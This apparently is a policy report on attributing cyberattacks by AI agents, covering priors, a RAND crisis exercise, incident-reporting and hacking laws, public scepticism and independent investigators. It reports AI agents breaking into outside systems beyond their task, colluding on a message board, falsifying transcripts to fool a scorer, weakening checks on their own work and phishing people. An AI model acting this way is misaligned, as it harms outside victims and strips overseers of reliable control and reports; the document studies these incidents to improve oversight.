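*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakened checks on its work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection of ordinary use. An AI model judged the sessions using detailed rules, and a second model challenged the severe findings. The misbehaviour wasn't hacking, and the figure can't serve as a prior for an attack because it is a share of sessions, not the share of attacks that come from undirected agents. But it is a reason to doubt that agents exceed their instructions only when somebody tells them to.

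### How much the prior matters

The two sides could agree on all the evidence in the worked example and still reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. The table shows the effect of raising or lowering the prior for an undirected AI while changing the prior for unaided human hackers by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Prior for an undirected AI | After the evidence of speed | After the records |
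| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 59.0% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 87.8% |

With the thresholds used earlier, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% would isolate the model only after seeing the records, while the other two would isolate it on the evidence of speed alone. None of the three would make a public announcement, although the one who started at 5% would be close. The choice of prior may therefore affect only how soon people act when the threshold is low, but it matters more for an accusation.

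The right prior also varies from case to case. Serious cases were extremely rare in Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, but Mythos 5 often went beyond the limits of AISI's hacking exercise. A low prior for an undirected AI still seems right when the source of an attack is unknown, but that prior would be much too low if the trail had already led to a hacking exercise with internet access. An investigator who raises the prior because of the trail should not count it again as new evidence.

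### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

When the attack is large enough, a wrong attribution could start a war. The research organisation RAND explored this in an exercise it ran four times in 2025, with different participants each time, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. About 50 people took part, a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played members of the National Security Council advising the president.

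In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread around the world, and their motives are unknown.

Players favoured different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

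The most probable culprit is not always the right one to respond to. If the players were 70% sure that China was responsible, military action might still be the worst choice, because there would be a 30% chance of attacking an innocent country whose help they urgently needed. To compare more than two explanations, a decision-maker can estimate how much harm would result from each response under each explanation, multiply it by that explanation's probability, and add up the results for each response.

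Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming inclined the players towards more aggressive responses. A real government that wrongly blamed a rival state could feel the same pressure.

The exercise shows how informed people reason about such a crisis, but it can't show whether their plans would work. The organisers also supplied the correct answer after a week, whereas real investigators might take much longer to find it. The players requested some abilities that the government lacked, such as a fast way to identify an AI agent's owner or to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

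### Responses that are right whoever is responsible

Because so much depended on attribution, the RAND players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whatever the source of the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

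"No-regret" is a slight exaggeration, because disconnecting a data centre could interrupt a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The players worried about the economic side effects of emergency measures, and they doubted that the government could shut down the right systems without taking many others offline. A more modest test is whether a measure would do more good than harm under each explanation that investigators still consider plausible. If it would, they don't need to settle on probabilities before they act.

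For a single company, several measures would usually pass this test. Cancelling stolen passwords and access keys locks out a criminal, a hijacked agent and an agent acting on its own. Fixing the flaw that let the intruder in also helps against all three. The company can warn other possible targets of the same attacker and share the technical details with them without naming a culprit. It can also save the transcripts and logs straight away, which takes little effort.

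Pausing the suspect agent, and others doing similar work, is a little more disruptive. But it protects against a malicious operator and a malfunction as well as an undirected AI, so the calculated threshold of 2% is probably too high. The other responses have to wait for attribution, because retraining a model is pointless if a criminal gave the order, and suspending a customer's account is unfair if the agent ignored the customer's instructions.

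Officials are likely to lose time if they discuss thresholds only once an attack is under way. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to deal with criminals using a powerful AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing. AI companies had no common answer either. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. A developer could set its own thresholds in advance, for example by requiring staff to pause an agent once the probability that it attacked without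 being directed to reaches 2%. It could also decide in advance who makes that estimate when the company needs the model.

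## What engineers, regulators and the public accept as proof

A developer that privately concludes its AI carried out an attack still has to convince others. Engineers will want data, a regulator may need the attack to match a definition in a statute, and the public may suspect that the claim is advertising. After July 2026, all three groups had such claims to judge.

### What engineers asked for

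OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack, on July 21, was a short overview. The engineers who challenged it mostly accepted that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and wanted to know why the agents had done it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival company, asked for a detailed transcript to learn whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it had rationalised what it did. Ryan Greenblatt, who later joined the outside investigation, listed 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

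Outsiders had good reason to want more than a summary. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, but the transcripts later showed that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The statement correctly attributed the break-in to the models but was partly wrong about their motive, and outsiders could not have corrected it without the transcripts.

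The reasoning in a transcript is sometimes only a summary. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, a smaller model summarises Mythos 5's chain of thought. At one point in the myNetwork campaign, the smaller model seemed to refuse to continue and wrote that it would not help with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal does suggest that the plan contained something the smaller model would not help with, but an engineer would prefer to see the plan itself.

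OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day the outside investigators published their 91-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. Companies can customise ExploitGym's standard prompts, so outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI's wording had encouraged the agents to go further than they otherwise would have.

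Engineers also want to see a serious search for ordinary causes, and OpenAI found several. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. Engineers find this kind of comparison convincing, but outsiders can't repeat it without the models and the test.

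Impossible tasks and weak safeguards made the attack much more likely, but they did not force every agent to take part. Some found the message board, saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. One called the hacking "clearly unethical."

### Would proof make a developer stop?

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that catching an AI in an escape attempt might not persuade its developer to stop using it. The transcript would be one among millions. Sceptical colleagues can say that models often do strange things, or that this one was imitating science fiction. Stopping would be expensive, and competitors would carry on.

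Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* restates the claim and adds that continuing to use the model could occasionally be right, if it helped to reduce a greater danger from other AIs. It also suggests that a company that finds a production model scheming should, at a minimum, announce the finding, halt nearly all use of models at least as capable, and resume only if independent experts agree that resuming is the best way to reduce risk. Shlegeris doubts that companies would do this.

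OpenAI's behaviour before the attack became public fits this prediction well. The company restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a server.

OpenAI did considerably more after the attack became public. It deactivated the research model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and postponed its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. It expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company that regarded the attack as a meaningless fluke would probably not have accepted these delays and expenses.

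However, OpenAI had never planned to sell the research model, so giving it up was relatively easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part but was already on the market, stayed in use. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

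OpenAI released that model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a new test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. But Astra tried to attack outsiders in some of AISI's simulated runs, though it usually called its surroundings fake. Its perfect score on a test based on one past attack is weak evidence about future attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

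Anthropic reached a different conclusion in August, arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, before the incidents.

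On July 28, over a thousand people at leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed it. The letter did not commit any company to stop. It was mainly about AI systems that build their successors, so signing it was not a judgment about the attack.

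Shlegeris was therefore partly right. OpenAI changed how it trained and monitored its models in response to the evidence, but it did not stop building more capable ones. This was also an easier test than the one he described, because the victim had already announced the attack. If a company catches an escape attempt inside its own systems, no outside victim can pressure it.

### What the law requires developers to report

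Regulators have to decide whether an incident fits a legal category. Most of the relevant categories concern harm, failed controls or unauthorised actions, and include little about an AI's motives.

| Law | What counts as a reportable incident | Does it require a finding about the AI's aims? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Only for deception |
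| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025 | Critical harm, or clear evidence of a greater risk of it from a model acting without a user's request, an escape or theft of weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use | No, but investigators may have to establish whether a user requested the behaviour |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No |

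New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original version is still a useful alternative because it would have covered an agent that acted without being asked, even if nobody was hurt.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a cyberattack by an AI without meaningful human oversight. When reporting an incident, the developer must briefly describe it and say why it qualifies, but does not have to explain the AI's goals.

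Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so the difficult question under SB 53 is whether the attack involved deception. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts, apparently to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer for the company could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. SB 53 also excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. A regulator could reply that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, and that the agents evaded security checks as well as the scorer. The answer could depend on the agents' purpose, which most of the definition ignores.

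If defenders stopped an AI's takeover attempt before anyone was hurt, the developer might have to report it in California only if it involved deception that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception is much harder to establish than an injury, and the developer would make the first judgement from its own records.

The EU's wording covers both incidents and malfunctions, so a company can report serious harm before it knows which occurred. A company that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models is expected to analyse the root cause. An adequate analysis could include the finding that training rewarded cheating, which is not a claim about what the model intended.

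Some proposed duties would not depend on attribution. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress after the July attack, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The security expert Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how its agents' attack differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. The main difference is intent. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, which was enough to convict him. OpenAI told its agents to hack programs in a test, and nothing published suggests that any employee wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

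One of Schneier's readers thought OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Someone who carelessly runs an agent that then breaks in by itself does not obviously meet that condition.

Prosecutors could instead try to prove wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would reveal a crime. Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could also affect the case. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the tests and missed early warnings, but failing to understand a warning isn't wilful blindness.

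Civil law depends less on intent. California generally doesn't allow a defendant to escape civil liability just because its AI acted autonomously. When Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that shopped through customers' accounts, the court focused on whether the access had continued after Amazon revoked permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. It granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. *The Economist* has speculated about treating AI developers like the owners of dangerous animals, who can often be liable for injuries even if they took care. A court would then not need to know why the animal attacked.

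The same difficulty arises in Britain, where the basic hacking offence requires a person to intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences in AISI's tests, but received no immediate answer.

### What the public believes

A survey published in June 2026 found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The survey predates the July attacks and is a poor guide to whether people would believe that an AI had carried out a particular attack. Researchers could test this by giving people the same account of an attack while varying who makes the accusation and how much evidence the accuser releases. People might trust a victim more than a developer, or a technical report more than a press release, but the available evidence about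 the July incidents is mostly anecdotal.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes hostile replies on the social network Bluesky to a post about OpenAI's agents. (The journalist who wrote it, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Some users called the story a marketing pitch. Another argued that any intent came from the prompt, and a third that the model had simply learned from hacker stories and science fiction.

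More evidence, such as an independent investigator's confirmation of the attack, could help with the first objection. It would do little to persuade someone who thinks software cannot have intentions. Investigators might have more success with that person if they left out the word "intent" and described what the agents did when something blocked them. The replies to one journalist's post don't show how common any of these views are.

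A similar dispute followed Anthropic's report in November 2025 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic had high confidence in the attribution, but critics said it had released too little technical evidence. In comments on Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), readers discussed a post by the researcher djnn, who wanted artefacts that defenders could use to look for the attack on their own networks. Others dismissed the report as hype.

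The request was reasonable, because internet addresses or file hashes would have let possible victims check part of the story. But one commenter noted that, by Anthropic's account, the hackers had relied mostly on freely available security tools, so many other intruders could have left the same traces. Even good indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did or who gave the orders. Anthropic's account logs were better evidence for both, but outsiders could not see them. Sceptics of the Sony attribution had been in much the same position in 2014.

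People may also demand less proof when they already distrust the suspect. Schneier suggests that the Hugging Face attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

### Publicity, poor containment or misalignment

The crudest version of the publicity theory, that OpenAI staged the attack, is very unlikely. Hugging Face reported an AI intruder five days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, and the outside investigators later read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI also risked prosecution, lawsuits and the loss of customers.

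More persuasive critics accept that the attack was real but object to how the companies described it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel argues that saying a model "went rogue" shifts blame away from the people who ran the experiment. Heather Ceylan, a security executive at the software company Box, observed that both companies came out looking good. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration. Astral Codex Ten adds that Hugging Face benefits when open-weight models are seen as heroic defenders, although the one it used only helped to analyse the attack. These incentives are a good reason to check the companies' flattering claims, though they don't show that any of them are false.

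The case for poor containment is strong because every July incident depended on a human decision or mistake. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI had been "completely reckless" in reducing safeguards, using inadequate sandboxes and failing to watch the agents closely enough. AISI accepted that its design choices had contributed to the myNetwork attack. OpenAI's models also broke into a real website after OpenAI's testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly gave them internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Better containment would probably have prevented all these attacks, whatever the models were trying to do.

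Containment does not explain why the agents chose to attack once they could. The Center for AI Safety calls the Hugging Face attack a demonstration of misalignment because nobody had told the models to do it. OpenAI also describes their behaviour as misaligned. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

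The best evidence for misalignment is that Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders in AISI's invented scenarios, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The containment was identical, so the models themselves must account for much of the difference.

Even so, misalignment in these models doesn't prove that alignment training fails. In a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models in the Hugging Face attack no alignment training. Although he expects developers to explain such evidence away, he also worried that people concerned about AI risk would overclaim and then look foolish when more evidence came out.

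The three readings are compatible, and people who argue over which is correct are often answering different questions. Poor containment made the attacks possible, misalignment helps explain why the agents carried them out, and publicity may have influenced how the companies described them.

### What each audience can see

Secrecy limits what anyone can prove, because a full transcript may contain working exploits, stolen passwords, other people's private data and details of how the developer trains its models. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, so a report that satisfies the regulator may do nothing to persuade the public. The ratings in the table are judgements based on these disputes, not survey results.

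| Evidence | Engineers | Regulators and courts | Public | What secrecy may hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete transcripts | Strong, especially with the prompt and raw reasoning | Strong on what the operator ordered | Mostly through short excerpts | Exploits, private data, training methods |
| Re-runs with one fact changed | Strong, especially if outsiders can repeat them | Helpful on cause, but reporting laws rarely require them | Hard to follow without an independent expert | Weights and test environments |
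| Technical indicators | Good for confirming an intrusion, poor on motive | Can link a suspect to an intrusion | Weak without explanation | Victims' identities and detection methods |
| Internal warnings and approvals | Helpful in finding ordinary causes | Strong on what people knew | Probably strong if they suggest negligence | Staff messages and legal advice |
| Proof of harm | Says little about cause | Often decides whether a law applies | Probably strong | Victims who stay silent, confidential reports |
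| A developer's own statement | A starting point | Can serve as an admission | Easy to dismiss as publicity | Whatever the developer leaves out |

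## Independent investigators with access to logs and model weights

If much of the evidence about an attack has to stay secret, someone outside the AI developer needs to read it on behalf of everyone who can't. The developer currently decides whether any outsider gets access, and on what terms.

### Why the developer should not be the only judge

A developer might protect its model's reputation by calling an attack an operational failure, protect managers who reduced safeguards by blaming the model, or protect both by blaming a customer. Outsiders therefore can't correct for this bias by assuming that developers always favor the same explanation.

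Honest developers also make mistakes. Anthropic's researchers first judged that attacks by its models were mostly operational failures, then withdrew this judgement after a closer look. The company deserves credit for doing so voluntarily, but the public had the wrong explanation for more than a month.

Preparing material for outside investigators can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic found its fourth incident this way, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

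### How air accident investigators work

In an article that Common Dreams quotes, Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the department's aviation regulator.

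The NTSB can investigate a crash without being invited, take custody of wreckage, inspect records and compel people to testify. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and any recordings until its investigators arrive. Regulations require airliners to carry recorders that survive most crashes, so the evidence exists even if the airline would not have chosen to keep it.

Investigators still depend on the companies involved, because nobody understands an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. The NTSB lets the manufacturer, the airline and others join an investigation as "parties". They supply engineers and help establish the facts, but may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives. The NTSB's own staff then analyse the evidence and write the report. The parties may submit their own conclusions, which the NTSB can reject.

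The NTSB investigates a crash to prevent another accident, not to decide who should pay. US law bars litigants from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use much of the factual material behind it. If the crash may have been a crime, the FBI can take over.

The investigation of EgyptAir Flight 990 resembles the problem of attributing an AI attack quite closely. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but even with good recordings and legal powers, it could not determine why he made them. Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault instead.

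The comparison is limited because an airline can't hide a crash, whereas an AI company may be the only one to know that its agent tried to break in somewhere. Air investigations also often take a year or more, which is too slow if the developer replaces its models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after the outside report on the Hugging Face attack appeared. Air investigators partly make up for the delay by publishing a preliminary report, normally within 30 days.

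### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it started work the next year within the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were government officials and security experts from private companies.

The board's best-known report, from 2024, examined how Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, then admitted to the board in November 2023 that it was inaccurate. The company corrected its public statement only the following March, after repeated questions from the board. Outsiders without legal powers could evidently still improve a company's account by being persistent.

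But the board could not compel anyone to cooperate, and it never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although Biden's order had told it to start there. It also had no protection from the department it belonged to, which dismissed all its members in January 2025, along with those of other advisory committees, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A body that may have to criticise powerful companies or the government needs members whom a new administration cannot dismiss at will.

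### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of what voluntary access can achieve. OpenAI agreed to it on July 29. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

The investigators were to find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair question, but its answer could shift some of the blame to the benchmark's creators.

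OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using during training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, of its internal investigation and of its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore say a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been negligent.

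Within those limits, the access was good. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but the company provided more data when they asked. It also raised the limit on their AI analysts from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models.

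"PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating, but until their third visit the investigators thought it meant a phase of some project. If they had published after two days, they would have missed most of the relevant transcripts and misunderstood part of what they had.

The most serious gap was that nobody could question or re-run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. It also removed some information about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators report no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

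Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views seem right. The report contains many embarrassing details that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private, but investigators who need to be invited back can't be fully independent.

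### Anthropic's agreements with METR

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks instead of a few days, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could reveal whether the attacks were part of a pattern. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The models still exist and Anthropic has re-run them, so METR could repeat the most important tests if the company lets it.

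METR does not seem to have published the results by December 5, 2026. Its home page that day featured its OpenAI investigation and other work but nothing on the Claude incidents, though the page is not a complete list. The eight weeks should have ended by late November, unless the investigation started late or the two sides extended it.

Other work by METR at Anthropic suggests what might happen to such a report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. But they had read only a report that Anthropic wrote, so they had few secrets to reveal.

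In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors.

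Deeper access therefore gave METR better evidence, but METR was less able to share it. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is also giving METR its myNetwork transcripts for an independent review. This makes METR the outside investigator in all three main cases from July. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. No second team is in place to notice if METR runs out of time or overlooks something.

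### What a fuller investigation would ask

METR published ideas for such investigations in July, before it went to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The table compares some of METR's questions with what the OpenAI investigation covered. The last column lists the access that would be most useful for each question.

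| Question | Covered at OpenAI? | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models took part, and under what instructions? | Yes | Prompts and transcripts |
| Did the agents conceal their actions or work together? | Yes | Complete transcripts and messages |
| Was the attack part of a wider pattern? | No | Transcripts from other periods |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No | The models themselves, in realistic simulations |
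| Did training reinforce the behaviour? | No | Training data and the staff who know it |
| Would the planned fixes remove the cause? | No | Models from before and after the fixes |

If investigators suspect a takeover attempt, the questions not covered are the most important. An agent's transcript may show that it sought administrator access for a benchmark, but investigators would have to run the model on other tasks to learn whether it seeks such access whenever it can.

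For the question about training, METR suggests using an AI classifier to search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough method is ablation: researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be very expensive for a large model, so investigators could try it first on a smaller one, though the result might not carry over.

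METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the basic facts quickly. The OpenAI investigation was one of the shorter ones, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not being a full one, but no full investigation has followed.

### What the law and the accord provide

Recent laws require developers to report some incidents, but do much less to let anyone investigate them.

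| Measure | Main duty | Access to the model after an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Report within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No specific right after an incident |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | Whatever each company agrees to |
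| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents involving the most capable models | The European Commission can request it |

None of the American measures appears to give an outside investigator the right to run the suspect model or inspect its weights. A court could order a company to hand over records, and perhaps weights, but someone would first have to sue or suspect a crime.

The EU comes closest to giving independent investigators this access. Under its AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through the company's usual interface or other technical means, including source code. This provision does not specifically mention weights. The Act also largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

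The reporting deadlines are useful for warning others, but far too short for attribution. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20. Seventy-two hours later it had not correctly identified the main model's role, and after 15 days it was still investigating. A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't make a company look for incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed from January to August.

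An annual auditor can check whether a company keeps proper logs and follows its own safety rules, both of which would make a later investigation easier. But an auditor who visits once a year may arrive after the company has deleted the evidence of a particular attack.

### A workable investigator

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that would investigate only extreme threats. The agency would have some white-box access to the AI. It would use this mainly to speed up behavioural tests, because interpretability tools can't yet reliably explain a model's decisions. After finding the root causes, the agency could order developers to improve their security.

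The NTSB can only recommend changes, and regulators sometimes ignore its recommendations. Even so, an agency that investigates AI incidents should probably let a regulator order changes, because investigators who had ordered a fix would be reluctant to find that it caused a later attack.

An investigation could reasonably start when an agent breaks into an outside system, takes administrator control of its developer's own machines, tampers with logs or monitoring, or tries to copy a model's weights. The rules should not depend on what the AI wanted, since the investigators are supposed to find that out, or require harm, since that would exclude failed attacks. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to notify the investigator on July 5, when it knew that its agents had been misusing its Artifactory server and found that somebody had taken the server over. Wijk and colleagues date the start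 of the attack on Hugging Face to July 11, six days later. The investigator would receive many notifications and could check most of them briefly.

A trigger should also require the developer to preserve evidence before anyone from the agency arrives. The developer would save the records and the exact model version, and send the investigator hashes of both the same day. The agency would need powers to demand documents and testimony from the developer, the operator and any company whose servers the agent used. Employees should be able to speak to the agency without their employer's permission.

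Investigators need to run the model, but they could do this at the developer's site, on isolated machines without internet access, while the developer kept an encrypted copy that neither side could open alone. If the agent might have compromised the developer's machines, or the developer itself was a suspect, the work would have to move to a secure government site.

Finding qualified investigators may be harder than writing the law. An investigation needs specialists in computer forensics, model training and interpretability, and many work for the companies they would investigate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which would be a sensible minimum. The developer's engineers could join as parties to explain their systems, as aircraft manufacturers do, but should not write the findings. Irene Solaiman,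 Hugging Face's head of policy, says tests should be repeatable, according to EconoTimes. An investigator's employer matters less if a second team gets the same result.

Government employees aren't automatically independent either. AISI was the operator in the myNetwork case and then investigated it. METR also runs hacking tests, and in August it disclosed that it had searched its own evaluations for attacks on outsiders and had so far found none (METR, 2026). Just as the NTSB doesn't run an airline, an AI investigator should avoid testing dangerous agents except to reconstruct an incident, and should hand over any case that involves its own work.

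Some investigations would cross borders. In the myNetwork case, a British operator ran an American company's model, and the agent deceived a student in Texas. In aviation, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and manufacturer may take part. For AI agents, it would make more sense for the operator's country to lead, because the operator is the most likely to have the transcript. The developer's and victim's countries would have a guaranteed role.

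Investigators should publish a preliminary account within about 30 days and a final report when it is ready. Each should give separate confidence levels for who acted, who was in control and why the attack happened. If investigators find evidence that a person ordered the attack, they should pass it to the police. As in aviation, courts could use the investigators' factual findings but not their conclusions on cause. This restriction might make engineers more willing to admit mistakes, though a company facing a large lawsuit would probably still be cautious.

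### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have legitimate secrets, but the investigator should decide what to withhold. In aviation, for example, the NTSB publishes the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the recording. The agency could also limit which of its own staff see sensitive details. AISI and Anthropic did this in the myNetwork investigation, where a few researchers from each organization read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group read versions without those details.

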